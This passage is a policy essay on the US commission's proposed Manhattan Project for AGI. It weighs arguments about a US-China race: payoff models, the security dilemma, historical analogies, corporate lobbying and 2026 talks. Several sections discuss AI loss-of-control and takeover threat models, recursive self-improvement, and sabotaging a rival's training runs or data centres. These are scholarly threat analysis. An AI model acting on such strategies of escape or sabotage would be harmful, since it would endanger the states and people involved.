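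AGI could break Ding's pattern, however, because AI systems might design their own successors, as electric motors did not. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, as central to the debate over American technology controls. If each system helped to build a much better one within months, a small lead could grow faster than a rival could close it, and reaching AGI first would matter a great deal. This is the best reason to doubt that the history of electricity is a guide to AGI. It does not by itself justify a state programme, because the companies might reach AGI first without one.

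### Palmer's objection

In September 2025 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, called for a Manhattan Project-like effort on AI and said that no area of the technology race with China was more important to win. Palmer (2025), in *China Brief*, his newsletter for Foreign Policy, replied that this widespread belief was wrong. He was responding to Slotkin and the race framing in general, and did not discuss the Commission's report.

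Palmer thought China hawks talked about AI because it was the easiest part of the competition to talk about, since the United States was slightly ahead and the contest suited its strength in software. The United States was far behind in clean energy. China installed 256 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2025, compared with 21 in the United States, and Chinese companies had invested more than $220 billion in clean energy abroad since 2022. Palmer also saw the United States falling behind in biotechnology. He exaggerated in calling AI the only major field in which America led, since the Commission's 2025 report credited the country with world-leading research in quantum technology.

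He also argued that the evidence for AGI within a few years was weak. That was reasonable in September 2025, but progress in 2026 has weakened the argument considerably. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The claim that AGI is distant is no longer a good enough reason to dismiss the Commission's proposal.

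Palmer's point about energy and biotechnology does not depend on when AGI arrives. A country can lead in AI and still have to buy its batteries and medicines from a rival. His energy figures may matter more if AGI is close, because data centres need electricity. Helberg had named energy as a bottleneck.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump used the comparison for a different goal, which was to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In November 2025 he signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which it likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data for researchers to use. Congress addressed AGI in the defence authorisation act for 2026 by directing the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. Neither measure established a race to AGI or gave AI suppliers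 a DX rating.

Congress has since taken an interest in diffusion. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote the use of American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The Commission did not publicly repeat its call for an AGI programme in 2025. Its first recommendation that year was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. Miller told reporters that the existing departments had worked separately and with different priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). On AI, the Commission wanted the government to track advanced chips and to let Chinese customers rent the most powerful ones through the cloud but not buy them. USCC's *Recommendations* lists the second-ranked recommendation, on "advanced technology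 competition" with China, as classified, so that recommendation could repeat the AGI proposal.

The closest public successor to the AGI proposal was a national goal called "Quantum First". USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) sets it out in much more detail than the AGI proposal ever had, with a 2030 deadline and three areas of use: cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The Commission also said being first would matter because a powerful enough quantum computer could break widely used encryption. It wrote that it "presumes" China is racing and probably hiding its most advanced work. That resembles Kuiken's argument about AGI, but this time the Commission told readers it was making an assumption.

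Schriver and Kuiken were the Commission's chair and vice chair by 2026, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Even so, Radio Free Asia's summary of the new recommendations, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), does not mention the AGI programme. The summary does not cover all thirty recommendations, but a renewed call for a Manhattan Project would have been hard to leave out. In August Kuiken had called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a retelling of a Reuters story by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

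One of the 2026 proposals would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. This would give American buyers some of the protection from shortages that the DX rating would provide, without the government having to rank their orders.

### What companies have done without a state programme

American companies have stayed ahead since 2024 without the programme the Commission wanted. Luong compared the computing power used to train leading models in 2025 and found that xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the state could pay for work on such a scale.

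The same paper shows that this advantage in computing power gives little protection. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined index of test results, at a quarter of the price. If far greater computing power had produced only a narrow lead, paying for more of it might not have produced a lasting one. That possibility weakens an argument a defender of the Commission could make, that so narrow a lead is exactly why the government should step in.

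The companies had help in achieving this. According to Stan, the Commission's 2026 report attributed China's "substantial" shortfall in computing power largely to American export controls. *AI innovation* (deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, 2026), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, traced the American lead to decades of federal investment in basic research and to universities that drew talented people. That record supports steady public funding of science, which differs from a crash programme with one goal.

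## Whether declaring a race would start one

Some critics think an American crash programme could be worse than a waste of money, because it could prompt China to start the very programme it was meant to beat. Their argument relies on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive, because each is unsure what the other intends.

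Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, applied this idea to AI and quoted the Commission's recommendation as a sign that Americans believe a race is under way. They wrote that China is not obviously racing but might feel compelled to if that belief took hold.

### The argument in four steps

1. Beijing has no crash programme to build AGI.
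2. Beijing would notice an American one.
3. It would respond with its own.
4. The response would leave the United States worse off.

Most specialists who have looked for a Chinese crash programme doubt that there is one. China would almost certainly notice an American project, because the Commission proposed it in public and Congress would have had to vote on the money. Katzke and Futerman pointed out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that even a secret project would need enormous data centres that other states could observe.

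The claim that Beijing would respond in kind has much less support. The main first-hand source is notes by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, on conversations during a two-week trip to China. Todd asked what might make the country take AGI seriously, and most people said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would do it fastest, especially if its explicit goal was US dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project might easily be self-defeating, and that anyone who went ahead with one anyway would need much stricter export controls.

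This is weak evidence, because Todd is not a China specialist and was guessing how China's leaders would react to something that had not happened. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a related argument in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. According to Branwen, the Chinese felt a "quiet confidence" that they could let the Americans go first and catch up later. But a reply in the forum thread *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quoted Hsu himself, who described a confidence that nothing outsiders did could stop China's rise. That is a different attitude, and it is weaker evidence of whether China would stay out of a race.

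The national AI plan that China released after AlphaGo's victory in 2017 is a firmer precedent, since that foreign success may well have led Beijing to act sooner. But the plan fell well short of a crash programme.

If China did respond with a crash programme, it could pool its scattered AI chips, and the United States would probably lose part of its lead. Both countries would also have less time to make their systems safe. Katzke and Futerman expected racing states to move research resources from controlling AI to making it more capable.

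### An illustration with numbers

Whether an announcement could lead Beijing to race depends on what each side stands to gain. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each entry is what one side gets, and the other side faces the same choice.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 2 and that the other side holds back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

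If Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60 per cent, it expects a payoff of 1.8 from holding back and 1.6 from racing, so it holds back. If an American announcement cuts that estimate to 40 per cent, the expected payoffs become 1.2 for holding back and 1.4 for racing, so Beijing races. It still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but now considers American restraint too unlikely to justify holding back.

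Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 4. The expected payoff from racing is then 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from not racing. Beijing should therefore race whatever it believes about Washington, and the announcement doesn't affect its decision.

Game theorists call the case with a payoff of 2 a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and the case with a payoff of 4 a prisoner's dilemma. Critics who fear that the Commission would start a race depend on the situation being a trust dilemma, while a defender who thinks China will race anyway depends on it being a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff could also fall between 2 and 4. At 2.5, for instance, a side should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is above two-thirds.

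*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which one state is ahead and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing is the only stable outcome when the winner's advantage outweighs the cost of losing control of the technology. As that cost rises, mutual restraint becomes possible. The incentive to race is strongest when the two states are almost level. This complicates the argument of critics who cite China's progress as a reason not to race, because a narrower gap could make racing more attractive to both sides.

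### What the winner would gain

A country that raced alone would gain a great deal if AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. Katzke and Futerman argued that a military advantage of this kind would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a weaker state could still threaten to retaliate. They thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was much more likely to provide such a lead than AGI, whose benefits might come from its spread through the economy. The Commission used the term AGI, but the second half of its definition comes close to superintelligence.

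Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in both countries, doubted that any such lead would last. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which criticises Washington's race framing in general, he argued that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy each advance. He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its export controls. He added that the American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work, so a lead of a few months might be gone before they could use it.

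Graylin's evidence about today's models is good, but it cannot show whether recursive self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead. Rhodium Group described two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. Others, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, see self-improvement as another step in normal development.

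Even a real lead might be hard to use. In *winning arms races*, Gwern Branwen asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China and China responded with a crash programme. It could try to cripple Chinese AI work by hacking, seek international backing for air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy a year of fast growth. Branwen did not count asking the AGI for a better idea as a plan, since it might recommend something the government was already unwilling to do.

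In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues objected that he assumed China would not attack first and Washington would care enough about safety to slow down. Their objection is reasonable, but Aschenbrenner at least explained what the lead was for, whereas the Commission never said what it wanted the United States to do after winning.

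### Two cases against the project

Katzke and Futerman accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and concluded that racing would be a mistake for that very reason. A rival facing permanent subjection might attack the project before it was finished. If the technology could overpower a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten its makers too. And the few people who controlled it could overthrow democracy at home. Because these dangers reduce the value of racing alone, Katzke and Futerman saw a trust dilemma, in which each state does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the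 other will.

They also gave an example in which a rational state would build superintelligence despite the danger. The state estimates a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds the technology, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the state does not. If it regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, it goes ahead. If it had estimated China's chance at 5 per cent, it would have held back. An unsupported claim that China is racing could therefore change the decision, so the missing evidence in the Commission's report matters for policy as well as for scholarship.

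In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rejected the Commission's proposal by name but had little faith in voluntary restraint. They argued that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that nobody could verify compliance. They thought the threat of sabotage would hold states back instead. A country that saw a rival close to dominance could corrupt the rival's training runs, hack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expected an American Manhattan Project to provoke such attacks.

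They criticized a project housed in a compound in the American desert that would seek a "strategic monopoly" on power, but the Commission had not proposed such a compound. That weakens their point about an easy target, though China might still object to the stated goal wherever the computers were. Sabotage also may not deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues found it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, although they thought this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

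### The missile gap and the German bomb

Lovely compared the Commission's report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. According to Obsolete, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the Americans had dozens.

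The comparison is fair as a warning about claims made without evidence. It is less useful for showing that such claims start races, because the Soviet Union already had a missile programme and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about it. The American build-up did not secure a permanent lead, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles.

The wartime bomb project began with a more reasonable fear. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Washington could not know that Germany decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. This supports Kuiken's case for acting before the evidence is complete. But the project continued even after Allied investigators had learned, by late 1944, how far behind the Germans were. Branwen thought its leaders should have asked then what they wanted the bomb for. The Commission's recommendation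 had no provision for checking whether China was actually racing, or for stopping if it was not.

The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project is the best historical evidence that a rival will respond with a programme of its own. Stalin ordered a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Yet his spies had told him about the American project years earlier, and he gave his own scientists only modest support until the Americans had shown that the weapon worked. This precedent suggests that Beijing might respond more strongly to an American AGI than to an American declaration of a race.

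### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the Commission can say that its call for a race might have added little, because Beijing would have known about the race without it. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 brought AI to the attention of China's leaders. In July 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance.

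China's reaction gives some support to each side. Beijing responded to the chip controls with a huge effort to make its own chips, which supports the view that it reacts to specific American actions. But years of American talk about a race have not led to a visible Chinese crash programme for AGI, so talk alone may matter less than the critics fear. Congress never funded the Commission's project, so nobody knows how China would have reacted if it had.

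A second reply is that China might not match American restraint. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites the Commission's recommendation, argues that Chinese espionage has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory and that the government cannot let this continue. If that is right, holding back would not stop China from benefiting from American work. This is a strong argument for better security, which the government could provide without announcing a race. Theft would also shorten any lead gained through a crash programme.

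American companies are already racing. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" to build superintelligence were under way. China can see the companies' spending, so a government programme might not look like much of a change. But Todd's notes suggest that a state project with dominance as its declared goal may frighten a rival more than companies seeking customers would.

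### How companies promoted the race

The companies also helped persuade Washington that there was a race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker first reported the story, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retold it.

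In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response and linked every proposal to it, including one on copyright. Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang wrote with two others, warned against a bid for monopoly.

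Transformer was writing about the race framing in general, and it acknowledged that some of its promoters have sincere concerns. A commercial motive does not make a claim false. The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tight export controls, while Nvidia has said that America wins by sharing its technology. Still, officials who hear about a race with China from firms seeking contracts or lighter regulation have good reason to ask for independent evidence.

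The article also includes one anecdote suggesting that American words affect the Chinese debate. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Unlike Todd's anecdote, this one concerns an effect that the participant said was already happening.

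### Talks and tighter controls in 2026

Declaring a race did not prevent the two governments from talking. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, in which the two sides would share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

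These steps could reduce the risk that one side misreads an accident as an attack, but they do not limit what either side builds. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. Public statements had not explained who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In terms of the payoff example, the talks may make each side slightly more hopeful that the other will show restraint, but they give neither a way to check.

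Both governments were tightening controls at the same time. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centres abroad. Beijing had limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. Rhodium Group estimated that strict American enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times to twelve. By 2030 the advantage could be between five and seventeen times, depending largely on how fast China expands its own chip production. The controls therefore pose a version of the same dilemma, since they also give China a reason to speed up that expansion.

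The Commission met some of this mistrust in July 2026, on its first visit to China since 2019. Schriver said the commissioners were travelling to understand the relationship, not to reset it, and Kuiken said that much of the American debate rested on outdated assumptions about China. They went to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou and met Chinese officials and think tanks, but several leading technology companies would not see them. Kuiken called the refusals "a data point", according to 观察者网's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨：被中方冷落了* (2026).

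The Chinese embassy in Washington welcomed the trip, according to a second 观察者网 report, but the state-run site China Economic Net published a commentary by 王 (2026), *The Uninvited Inspectors*. David Zhang of Trivium China suggested that the companies stayed away because anything they said could appear in the Commission's next annual report as a reason for new restrictions. If he is right, the refusals are poor evidence of a hidden AGI effort. They still left the Commission, which plans to return every year, with less first-hand evidence about Chinese AI than it had sought.
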